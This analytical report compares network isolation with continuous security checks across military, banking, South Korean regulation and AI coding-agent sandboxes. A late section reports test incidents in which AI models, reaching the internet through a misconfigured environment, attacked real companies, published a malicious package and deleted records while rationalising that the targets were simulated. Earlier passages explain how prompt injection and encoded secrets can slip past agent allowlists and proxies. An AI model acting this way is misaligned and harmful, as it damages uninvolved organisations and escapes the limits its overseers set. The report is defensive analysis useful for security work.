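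- An office of the NSA, described in NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, sets standards for how the devices are to work and filter data, and keeps a list of approved models. One transfer device from AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, went through months of laboratory testing to get on the list.
- The unit must show that it needs the connection. U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) has the owner of the system identify the need and an Army office confirm it. The owner may request only a model on the NSA office's list.
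- Two further boards must then approve the connection. The first reviews risks to the military's shared networks, and DISA's *DSAWG Overview* calls it the "community jury" for that purpose. The second is the defence department's risk management committee.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) reserves decisions about department-wide risk for a designated department-level official. This makes sense because a leak through one unit's device could expose everyone else on the network. The instruction also requires units to replace devices on a retirement list. Even a device model that passed every test gets permission only for a particular use and a limited time.

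### A contract after a bank robbery

Banks accepted a similar discipline without a new law. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 requests over the Swift payment network, asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer $951 million from the central bank's account. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million. About $20 million of that came back from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a misspelt name, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

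The thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's own computers, not Swift's central network. They found their way to the machines that ran Swift's software and used valid credentials to send the requests. They also installed malware that hid the evidence by interfering with the bank's records and printed confirmations. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had connected its Swift machines with cheap second-hand network switches.

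Swift, a cooperative owned by its member institutions, cannot pass laws, but it can set conditions for using its network. It launched a security programme later in 2016 and published mandatory controls the following year. Members must keep the machines that handle Swift messages in a secure zone, separate from the general office network, and restrict those machines' internet access. Staff outside the zone typically log in through a dedicated intermediate server, much as a turbine engineer does under CIP-005. Other controls cover passwords, software updates and the detection of unusual activity.

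Each member must declare every year whether it complies, and an independent assessor must support the declaration. Swift can report members that fall short to their supervisors. Banks can also ask to see one another's declarations, so others may hesitate to deal with a bank that has poor security. These measures give Swift some of the power of a regulator, even over banks in countries whose own regulators require less.

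### An agent behind a proxy

Developers of coding agents have arrived at much the same design. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which has no ordinary internet connection and can reach the network only through a proxy running outside it. When a command tries to reach a website, the proxy compares the domain with an allowlist. If the domain is new, the user can refuse it, allow it once or add it to the list permanently. The proxy has to be outside the sandbox because an agent that could change the proxy's settings could remove its own restrictions. NERC protects management interfaces for the same reason.

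The design protects a developer only when it is switched on. According to *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide by the software company makandra, Claude Code by default runs commands with the user's own permissions and relies on asking the user first for protection. Once the developer enables the sandbox, it blocks outbound traffic until the user approves a destination. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* adds that this sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not some other parts of a session, including the agent's built-in tools and its connectors to outside services. To put everything behind one boundary, the developer has to run the whole program inside a sandbox. Otherwise, the agent's commands reach the network through a single monitored point, but other tools may connect by other routes.

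OpenAI starts from a stricter default, with the network off while the agent works. But a June 2026 version of its documentation shows how easily a developer can allow too much access when loosening the local default. One setting turns the network on, and a second, off by default, starts a proxy that enforces an allowlist. A developer who changes only the first gives the agent's commands unrestricted outbound access. If the developer also turns on the proxy, the allowlist starts empty, so the proxy blocks every external site until someone adds it to the list.

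With the proxy on, Codex also blocks connections to private addresses, such as those of other machines in the same office. An attacker could try to bypass this block with a domain name that looks public but leads to an internal machine. Codex checks for this, but OpenAI warns that the check cannot eliminate the risk and recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects such attacks. Web search works separately. By default, Codex reads search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new instructions to the agent. Codex switches to live results when the user gives it full access.

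Since July 2025, GitHub has let a project's administrators adjust its coding agent's default firewall by allowing more sites, dropping the recommended allowlist to tighten access, or turning the firewall off (GitHub, *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). Simon Willison, who is not involved in OpenAI's product, thought its combination of no internet by default and an optional allowlist "looks sensible".

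These defaults resemble CIP-005's rule of denying everything except what the work needs. But an entry in Codex's allowlist consists of a domain and the word "allow" or "deny". A grid company would also have to document why it needs the connection. Without a recorded reason, a developer who inherits the list cannot easily tell which entries are still necessary, and few people will delete one if doing so might break something.

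### What an allowlist cannot see

An allowlist can confirm that a request is going to a permitted place, but not what the request is for. Suppose a developer allows github.com so that an agent can download shared code. The agent then reads a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the project's secret keys into a public GitHub repository. A filter that checks only the domain, as Anthropic's standard one does, would allow both the download and the theft because both go to github.com.

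A shorter list of allowed sites helps, because each popular site offers many services that an attacker could misuse. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, argues that OpenAI's preset list of common domains leaves several ways for data to escape, and that researchers have demonstrated working attacks. Allowing only requests that fetch data is another partial remedy, but an agent can still send out a secret in the address it requests.

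The Bangladesh Bank theft shows the same weakness in a system built for much higher stakes. The fraudulent requests came from the right bank, with valid credentials, and went to the right destination. An allowlist of Swift members would have let them all through. The New York Fed stopped most of them partly by luck. Reuters reported that the address of a Philippine bank branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. Staff questioned what the payments were for only after this match led them to look at the requests more closely.

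Developers can try to build that second look into the proxy. Anthropic lets customers replace the standard proxy with one that enforces their own rules on outgoing traffic. Such a proxy could decrypt requests, then allow uploads to only one repository or block anything that resembles a secret key. It would then work like the filters in a cross-domain solution and have the same weakness. An agent that encoded the key or split it into pieces might get it past a filter that searched for the original text.

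Judging purpose requires some knowledge of the task, and OpenAI has built a reviewer with that knowledge. When a developer enables it, this second agent checks requests for approval for signs of data theft or attempts to find passwords, among other things. But OpenAI says it reviews only actions that already need approval, such as a network request that the sandbox has blocked. An upload to a site on the allowlist needs no approval, so the reviewer doesn't check it.

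## The case for replacing isolation with continuous checks

Supporters of continuous checks argue that a strong perimeter can make the systems behind it less secure. When staff believe that no outsider can reach a server, they put off patching it, share its password and let any office computer connect to it. An intruder who gets in once, perhaps with a stolen password or an infected disk, can then move easily from machine to machine.

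The larger a network is, the more likely it is that an attacker has compromised one of its computers. Suppose a bank has 5,000 internal computers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will be compromised that year. The bank should therefore assume that an attacker is already inside and check internal requests too.

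Heo Se-kyung of the Financial Security Institute, which advises South Korean financial firms on security, made this case at a conference in November 2026. *Financial Sector Ahead of Looser Network Separation* (Lee, 2026) reports that Heo told firms to stop trusting users and devices just because they are inside the network. As the network boundary disappears, Heo said, security has to centre on the data and on constant verification. For example, a bank could encrypt a customer's file and attach a label listing who may open it. The encryption and the label would stay with the file when someone copied it to a laptop, and the bank's software would check the reader's identity each time the file was opened.

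Supporters of replacing isolation also complain that it cuts defenders off from their tools. Electronic Times' *From "Separation" to "Responsible Connection"* (2026), an opinion column about financial technology companies, gives two examples. An isolated company has trouble sending its security logs to an outside AI service for live analysis. Some security products on the internal network also cannot contact their makers for automatic updates, so staff carry the patches in by hand. A nuclear plant can tolerate that delay because its shutdown system rarely changes, but a bank changes its software often, serves millions of people over the internet, and faces attackers who can use whatever tools they like.

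### The attack behind South Korea's rule

South Korea is a good place to examine this view because its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), imposed isolation on a whole industry and now plans to phase it out.

On 20 March 2013, attackers disabled the computer systems of several banks and broadcasters. According to *A Study of Network Separation in the Financial Sector* (Park, Jung and Lee, 2016), the malware was disguised as a software patch, reached office computers through the banks' own patch-management systems, and then deleted data. The attack lends support to both isolation and continuous checks. Isolation might have kept the attackers away from the patch-management systems, but the damage spread because office computers trusted whatever those systems sent them.

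The FSC's main answer was isolation. In July 2013 it ordered financial firms to physically separate their data centres by the end of 2014. Bank headquarters and branches had to separate their office networks, physically or logically, by the end of 2015, and other institutions had to do so by the end of 2016.

The first paragraph of Article 15 of the FSC's supervisory regulation on electronic finance sets out the rules. Item 3 requires firms to block internal business systems, including office computers, from the internet and other outside networks. Item 5 is stricter and requires physical separation for the servers in a firm's computer room and for any terminal that staff use to operate, develop or secure them, so the security team's own machines must be offline too. Item 4, which is less well known, requires firms to minimise the automatic distribution of files inside the network and to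 verify the integrity of what they distribute. This check on internal traffic addresses the way the 2013 malware spread more directly than isolation does.

Firms soon protested that they needed outside connections for ordinary work, such as transfers to other banks and credit checks. In 2015 the authorities wrote exceptions that let a firm connect to a particular outside institution through only the ports it needed, share some systems with its affiliates, or allow remote access in an emergency. To use an exception, the firm had to assess the risk, apply compensating measures from an official list and get approval from its own security committee. For remote access, the list included a second proof of identity, encryption, and a record of all work done, which a manager had to check every day. These measures verify people and their actions, and later exemptions have also required compensating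 measures.

In 2022, the FSC credited the rule with a significant fall in hacking and in cyber accidents that disrupted financial networks. This comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of banks' other security work after 2013, but it is a reason to be careful about removing the rule. At the same time, the FSC said it would exempt development and test servers, which hold no personal credit information.

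### From trials to a standing exemption

Two years later the regulator proposed to change the whole system. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) explains that most generative AI services run in the cloud, where isolated firms could not reach them. The FSC therefore offered access through its regulatory sandbox, a legal trial scheme that lets a particular firm depart from a rule under set conditions. This is unrelated to the software sandbox around an AI agent.

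*Network Separation Rules to Be Eased So That Financial Firms Can Use Generative AI* (2024), by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes the roadmap's three stages. In the first, a firm could apply to connect its internal systems to an outside AI model and process pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the details that identify a customer. If the AI company was foreign, its contract with the firm had to require it to cooperate with Korean inspectors. In the second stage, the FSC would turn successful trials into permanent rules and start to let firms process real credit information. In the third, a new law would replace the list of required measures with security goals. Firms would choose their own controls, the authorities would verify them, and a firm whose security failed would face larger damages and fines.

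The final stage would replace South Korea's rule requiring a specific barrier with one requiring a result, as the American nuclear rule does. But it would rely more on punishment after a failure. Fines can give a bank's directors a reason to spend money on security, but they work less well when a firm underestimates its own risk or cannot pay for the damage it causes.

Cloud software was the first to move from trial to permanent rule. By January 2026, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) had let 32 firms use 85 cloud programs under the sandbox, and it judged this record sufficient for a standing exemption (*Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry*, 2026). Since 20 April 2026, firms have been able to use such software for office work without applying to the regulator. The exemption excludes any use involving customers' identification numbers or credit information.

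The exemption applies only to office devices under item 3 and leaves the servers under item 5 isolated, according to the law firm Kim & Chang in *Exemption from Network Separation for SaaS on Internal Business Networks*. Firms must still apply to the sandbox to use even pseudonymised credit data. An employee can therefore open a cloud calendar on an office laptop but cannot put a customer's loan file in it. The laptop may connect only to approved cloud programs, each of which must first pass an assessment by the Financial Security Institute. The main procedural change is that a firm now evaluates its own controls every six months and reports to its internal security committee, instead of submitting the controls to the authorities for review.

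### The relief after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model gave the regulator a reason to open the computer room as well. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Firms to Use Generative AI on Internal Networks* reports concern in May 2026 that Mythos could find old flaws that ordinary security programs miss, and plan and carry out attacks by itself. The FSC decided to let selected firms use similar models for defence. Its vice chairman, Kwon Daeyoung, compared the threat to cold viruses, which people must manage continuously because they cannot block them completely.

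To qualify, a firm needed at least 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) in assets, at least 1,000 regular employees and a dedicated security chief. Forty-nine firms met the criteria, and ten received places in the first round.

The relief is a no-action letter, in which a regulator promises not to penalise specified conduct but leaves the law unchanged. Under the Financial Supervisory Service's *No-Action Letter*, a selected firm may connect its computer-room systems, and the terminals that staff use to secure them, directly to outside AI and cloud security services for one year. The letter therefore suspends Article 15's strictest requirement, item 5, for those connections.

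The supervisor attached a long list of conditions:

- The service must hold a recognised cloud security certificate. If it is a generative AI service, the firm must use a paid, managed version under a contract that forbids training on the firm's data.
- The firm must control connections to the rest of the internet, outside programming interfaces and third-party apps.
- Users get only the access they need and log in with more than one proof of identity, and the firm must protect its API keys and administrator accounts.
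- The firm must monitor whether customer information enters or leaves the service, and keep logs of connections, administrators' actions and unusual behaviour for at least a year.

The second condition amounts to an allowlist, so the relief keeps the boundary and makes a small opening in it. The other conditions govern who uses the opening and what goes through. South Korea has so far combined controlled connections with continuous checks and has not tried the checks alone.

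In September the Financial Services Commission widened the scheme. Its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won in assets and 300 regular employees, which 59 firms met. It also admitted electronic payment and similar companies that handled at least 2 trillion won in transactions a year and earned more than a tenth of their sales from electronic finance. That added 16 companies, for a total of 75 competing for 15 places. The security chief still could not hold another technology post, a condition meant to stop one person from both running the systems and judging their safety.

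The FSC was due to announce its choices on 7 October. Park and Cho (2026), in *Spate of Hacks Slows Easing of Network Separation*, reported that the FSC postponed the announcement the day before, after a series of breaches that also affected firms from the first round. Two days earlier, a senior official had said that the separation rule had little direct connection to the leaks, and that the authorities still needed to relax it to prepare for more advanced AI attacks.

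### The plan to end the rule

The breaches delayed the second round but did not change the regulator's direction. On 5 November, FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon announced a task force to replace the separation rule with an AI-based security framework. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the task force is to produce a plan by the first quarter of 2027. Its members come from the financial authorities, the science ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the financial industry and private security firms. They will set the criteria for lifting the rule and decide what firms must do instead. The authorities will lift the rule first for firms they consider better able to manage cyber risks.

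On 1 December, the FSC made this part of a broader plan for AI in finance. According to *Financial Sector to Speed Up AI Transition* (Do, 2026), the FSC will seek to lift the rule for firms with advanced security and widen the exemptions for testing new technology. It will also use the regulatory sandbox to test AI agents that carry out financial transactions for customers. Existing law is based on a person choosing a product or ordering a payment, so the FSC intends to settle what an agent may do and who is liable when it causes a loss. It also plans common standards for identifying agents, delegating customers' authority to them, checking transaction terms and keeping transaction records.

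The regulator's case rests on an argument that its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, made to parliament in October. *FSC Chairman: "AI Attacks Must Be Stopped with AI"* (Do, 2026) reports him saying that there is no choice but to use AI to stop AI. Attackers can use a powerful model to search a bank's software for flaws. If the bank runs a comparable model first, it can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. But the most capable models run on their developers' servers, and item 5 forbids the bank's systems from contacting those servers, which gives attackers a head start.

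This is a good argument for connecting security tools, but the FSC needs another argument for lifting the rule. To search its code for flaws, a bank could copy the code to a separate machine, connect that machine to the model and leave its live servers isolated. Live monitoring is harder because the AI service needs a constant supply of logs. A diode could send the logs out and block commands from coming back, but the bank would then need its own staff or software to act on a warning. The rule's critics have a stronger argument when they say that temporary relief discourages investment. The lawmaker Park Min-kyu noted that the relief lasts only a year, with no provision for renewal, and that the permanent cloud exemption excludes AI services for security. A permanent exemption for security tools would address that complaint without connecting anything else.

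Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, wants regulators to keep network separation but set its level according to the importance of the systems and data. Hwang told the Korea Times that separation has helped to stop intrusions from spreading to critical financial systems, and that every new outside connection gives hackers another opportunity. Hwang also wants regulators to focus less on a deadline and more on each firm's internal controls.

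Hwang and the FSC agree that firms need better controls before they connect more systems. The FSC plans to sort firms by ability, so a capable bank might eventually connect everything, including the ledger that records who owns what. Hwang would instead sort systems by importance, so even the best bank would keep its ledger isolated, while a less capable bank might be free to connect its marketing department. Hwang's approach seems better for limiting the worst outcomes, because a good security team makes a break-in less likely but doesn't reduce the harm from a corrupted ledger. A firm's ability still matters for deciding which of its less important systems it can safely connect.

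Continuous checks are also most demanding in the ability they require of firms. A diode keeps blocking inbound traffic when nobody is watching, but continuous checks need people to set permissions, investigate alarms and update the rules. Park Min-kyu told parliament that South Korean savings banks have only about six security staff on average. Yeom Heungyeol, a professor of information security at Soonchunhyang University, warned in The Asia Business Daily that relaxing separation may create new routes of attack, and called for several layers of protection, including zero trust. At the November conference, a PwC consultant advised firms to plan their investment in three- and five-year stages before separation is fully lifted. Small firms may therefore need to keep their isolation long after large ones have replaced it.

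### How the US military checks each request

The US Department of Defense has one of the largest programmes for continuous checks. Its 2022 zero trust strategy required every part of the department to complete 91 security activities, called the target level, by the end of September 2027. A more advanced level adds 61. The strategy groups this work under seven headings: users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation, and activity monitoring.

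Suppose, for example, that an officer at an air base wants to read an aircraft's repair history. Under zero trust, an enforcement point in front of the server receives the request and queries a policy engine for a decision (both terms are NIST's). The engine checks the officer's credentials, whether the laptop is registered and has current patches, and whether the officer's job involves this type of aircraft. It also reads the label on the record and compares the request with the officer's usual behaviour.

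If the officer normally opens ten records a day and the account has just requested 4,000, the engine can refuse the request or demand further proof of identity. It can also end a session, for example when a scanner finds malware on the laptop. The department divides its networks into small segments, so a thief who takes over the session may reach the repair records but not the payroll. The system logs each decision, and analysts use the logs to detect misuse and improve the policies.

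This design creates a central point of failure. An attacker who controls the policy engine, or the system that issues identities, can approve their own requests. The policies are also hard to get right. With 1,000 users and 1,000 resources there are a million possible pairings, so administrators have to group users into roles. A role broad enough to be convenient usually allows more than any one person needs.

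The military has kept SIPRNet separate while adopting zero trust, and it still requires approved devices for transfers between classifications. Its zero trust strategy calls for checks inside both classified and unclassified networks, and the department issued separate zero trust guidance for operational technology in November 2025. The programme shows that a very large organisation with strong boundaries considers them insufficient, but it offers little support for removing them.

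### Grading government networks in South Korea

South Korea's government is already trying something close to Hwang's proposal. Public bodies began separating their networks in 2006, years before the banks. The National Intelligence Service, which oversees government network security, has since developed the National Network Security Framework (N2SF) to replace uniform separation. It published the first full version of the guidelines in September 2025.

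Under N2SF, an agency first sorts its information and systems into three grades. Classified covers matters such as defence, diplomacy and criminal investigations. Sensitive covers other information the agency may not publish, such as personal data, and everything else is Open. The agency then looks for threats wherever users, devices and data of different grades interact. It chooses controls to address those threats, such as identity checks, limits on permissions, restrictions on data flow and isolation itself. A review then determines whether the controls are adequate.

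Suppose an official wants a commercial AI service to summarise a published report. Under uniform separation, the official would have to switch to an internet-connected computer. Under N2SF, the agency could allow the request from an ordinary work computer because the report is Open, if controls stop other files from being sent with it. A list of citizens' medical claims would have to stay on systems approved for Sensitive data, and a defence plan would stay behind much stronger isolation.

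Security then depends on grading documents accurately. An official in a hurry has a reason to grade a document Open, while a nervous manager may grade everything Sensitive and bring back uniform separation. Documents that are harmless alone can also be sensitive in combination. For example, a duty roster and a travel schedule could together show when a building will have no guard. The intelligence service sits on the financial task force, so it can use its experience with these problems to help design the new rule for banks.

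### What the checks would require of an agent

The FSC plans to trial financial agents. Suppose a customer asks one to move 2 million won of savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. The agent has to read the customer's balance, visit websites to compare rates and order a transfer.

The agent first needs its own identity. If it logs in with the customer's password, the bank cannot tell which of them ordered the transfer, or stop the agent without locking out the customer. The US defence programme requires software that acts on a network, which it calls a "non-person entity", to have an identity, as people do. For a financial agent, the bank would also need to know who delegated the task and which company runs it. But an identity proves only where a request came from. If a comparison website contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to pay a stranger, the agent's credentials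 will still be genuine.

Narrow permissions can limit the harm from such an attack. The customer might let the agent read one balance and transfer up to 2 million won, only to accounts in the customer's own name, until midnight. The bank would then refuse the payment to the stranger, even though the agent had identified itself correctly.

These permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an employee. A bank clerk may do the same job for years, but an agent's needs change with each task, and it may find halfway through that it needs more access. If it has to ask each time, the customer will probably start approving requests without reading them, as Claude Code's users tend to do. A person or program has to write permissions that are wide enough for the task and narrow enough to stop a theft, before anyone knows exactly what the task involves.

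N2SF's grades are also hard to apply to an agent because it carries information from one step to the next. Once it has read the customer's balance, it could reveal the figure in a search query to an Open website. One remedy is to give the agent the highest grade of anything it has read and block it from lower-graded destinations for the rest of the session. The agent would then have to compare interest rates before it looked at the balance. Alternatively, one agent could browse without access to customer data and pass a list of rates to another agent that makes the transfer. The list might still contain hidden instructions, so the second agent would also need narrow permissions.

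The agent's operator would also have to record every action, including the request, the permission that allowed it and the result. The record should include what the agent read beforehand. Otherwise, investigators might see that the agent tried to pay a stranger without learning that it was following instructions on a website. The operator should store the log where the agent cannot alter it, and protect it as carefully as the customer's account, since it will contain much of the same information. Because a bank can complete a transfer in seconds, a monitoring program would have to read the log as the agent works and be able to suspend the agent's permissions before its next request.

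## Does the isolation exist in practice?

Every isolation rule depends on the network being as separate as its owner's documents show. If it isn't, the owner pays for isolation without getting the protection. A network diagram shows what engineers meant to build, but someone may have added a connection since, or may carry a laptop in and out every week.

### Four boundaries that failed

Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio believed that a firewall protected their network. The firewall blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, used to spread in January 2003. But a contractor had a high-speed line into the company's office network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the contractor's computers and spread over that line to the office network, then to the plant's network, where it infected a server that lacked a patch Microsoft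 had released six months earlier.

The flood of traffic disabled a display of the plant's safety readings for almost five hours and its process computer for more than six, according to an information notice the NRC sent to other operators that August. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the analogue instruments kept working. Staff noticed that the network was slow, and the investigation that followed revealed the contractor's line. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, told the NRC that only some of its network staff had known about the line. Eleven months before the infection, the NRC had ordered operators to address certain cyber vulnerabilities, and the threats it identified included access by modem. The order's requirements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they covered a line like this one.

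The US military's classified networks had no direct link to the internet when malware infected them in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, described the infection two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. Someone at a base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into a military laptop, and malware written by a foreign intelligence agency spread through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn wrote that the malware was in a position to send out operational plans, but did not say that it had sent any. The Washington Post later reported that NSA analysts discovered the malware when they picked up a signal it was using to try to contact its makers from inside a classified network. The Department of Defense banned removable drives for more than a year.

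Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz also kept its control computers off the internet. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, got in anyway and changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, and researchers at the security company Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers infected contractors' computers, and the contractors carried the program in on laptops or drives. Nobody has publicly established who brought it into the plant. A Belarusian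 antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting.

South Korea's military keeps its intranet separate from the internet. In September 2016, malware spread to military computers through a server that distributed antivirus updates, much as the 2013 attack on the country's banks had used their patch-management systems. A lawmaker said a leak of secrets was unlikely because the intranet had no connection to that server. In December the defence ministry admitted that the intruders had reached the intranet. Investigators had found a server at a military data centre connected to both networks, and military prosecutors said in 2017 that a contractor had left the link in place. The malware infected about 3,200 computers, about 700 of them on the intranet. Another lawmaker, Rhee Cheol-hee, later said that the hackers took 235 gigabytes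 of documents, including wartime plans, and that the military had not identified most of what it lost.

### Links, disks and contractors

At Davis-Besse and in South Korea, the isolation failed because somebody had connected two networks for a practical reason and the link was forgotten. The people who relied on the separation either did not know about the link or did not act on it. An inspection of the cables could have found the link in both cases.

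Natanz was physically disconnected from outside networks and, as far as the public accounts show, so were the American classified networks. People carried the malware across the gap in both cases, so inspectors checking the cables would have found nothing wrong.

Contractors were involved in both forgotten links and probably in the infection at Natanz. They need access to do their work, they use their own equipment, and they leave when the job is over. A temporary connection can then stay in place because each organisation assumes that the other has removed it. Contractors' equipment can also be left outside the rules by accident. In 2012, the NRC accepted the nuclear industry's guidance on which systems the agency's cyber rule covers, but warned that one passage could be misread as excluding digital test and maintenance equipment, which the agency said the rule did cover.

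In all four cases, staff or outside experts noticed a symptom, and investigators then worked back to the route. None of the discoveries came from a routine check that the network was still separate. Routine checks may still be useful, because a forgotten link that an inspector finds and unplugs seldom makes the news. For the same reason, we can't estimate how often isolation fails from four famous cases. But they show that it can fail at organisations with a great deal to lose, and that the owners may not find out until something breaks.

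### Anthropic's open test environment

Anthropic made a similar discovery in July 2026. It began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked at 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

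All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems the models could attack. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the connection.

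The incident with the most serious direct effect involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

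Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had not targeted. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for the fictional target to install. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that download new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

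When an internal research model could not reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It eventually noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

In August, while gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them, from January, was a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, the model had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but an error in the test software kept the session going. It tried to give up seven more times. It also found an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, changed its settings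 and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its text budget.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

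The known break-ins occurred in seven runs, a tiny share of the total. But the environment had an open route to the internet in January, and nobody noticed until July. The two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not detected the intrusions either. As in the historical cases, no routine check exposed the open connection. Anthropic investigated because another company had published an embarrassing report.

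The same supplier's mistake also affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise because a fictional target's name turned out to be a real address. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's account of a similar intrusion through an Irregular environment, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, which is a fair description of how the models got out. A company that supplies several AI developers can pass the same fault to all of them, whereas Davis-Besse's contractor exposed one plant to infection.

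### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. According to the prompts, everything the models could reach was simulated, and the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. On this view, the models had attacked real companies by mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

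By 31 August Anthropic was describing alignment problems as well as a security failure, and on 9 September it published a detailed assessment. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

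The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the tool results the model had received during the incident. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. At one point it wrote that uploading the package would be wrong if the registry were real, then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

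Researchers also tested whether better evidence would have changed what the model did. They replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live and on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

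These results count against the July explanation. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely. But the replays are limited evidence because they start after the model has already gone wrong, and other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

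The evidence about the other models was mixed. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model did test whether its surroundings were real, but it wrongly decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time, so the original stop, which had looked like a sign of progress in July, may have been luck.

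Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but concluded that it had probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks a task. The company had worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more useful. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the gap between the models is large.

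Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which also built the models. The revised diagnosis is less flattering to the company than the first, which is a reason to give the revision some credence. To get an outside view, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

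METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by early December. It has published two other pieces on Anthropic since the agreement, but neither is the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

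The configuration error explains how the models could reach the internet, and the misaligned behaviour explains what they did there. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the behaviour makes a gap in the isolation much more dangerous. The contractor's line at Davis-Besse did no harm until a worm happened to travel along it. An agent in a hacking test is already inside. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models could spend most of that time looking for another way to finish the task.

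### Checking that the boundary is closed

The NRC's staff and Anthropic both recommend checking the isolation itself, with methods suited to their equipment. The NRC's staff advise tracing cables, which takes time but can reveal unrecorded links because it starts from the equipment. In South Korea's military data centre, an inspector who traced the cables from the shared server would have found that it was connected to both networks.

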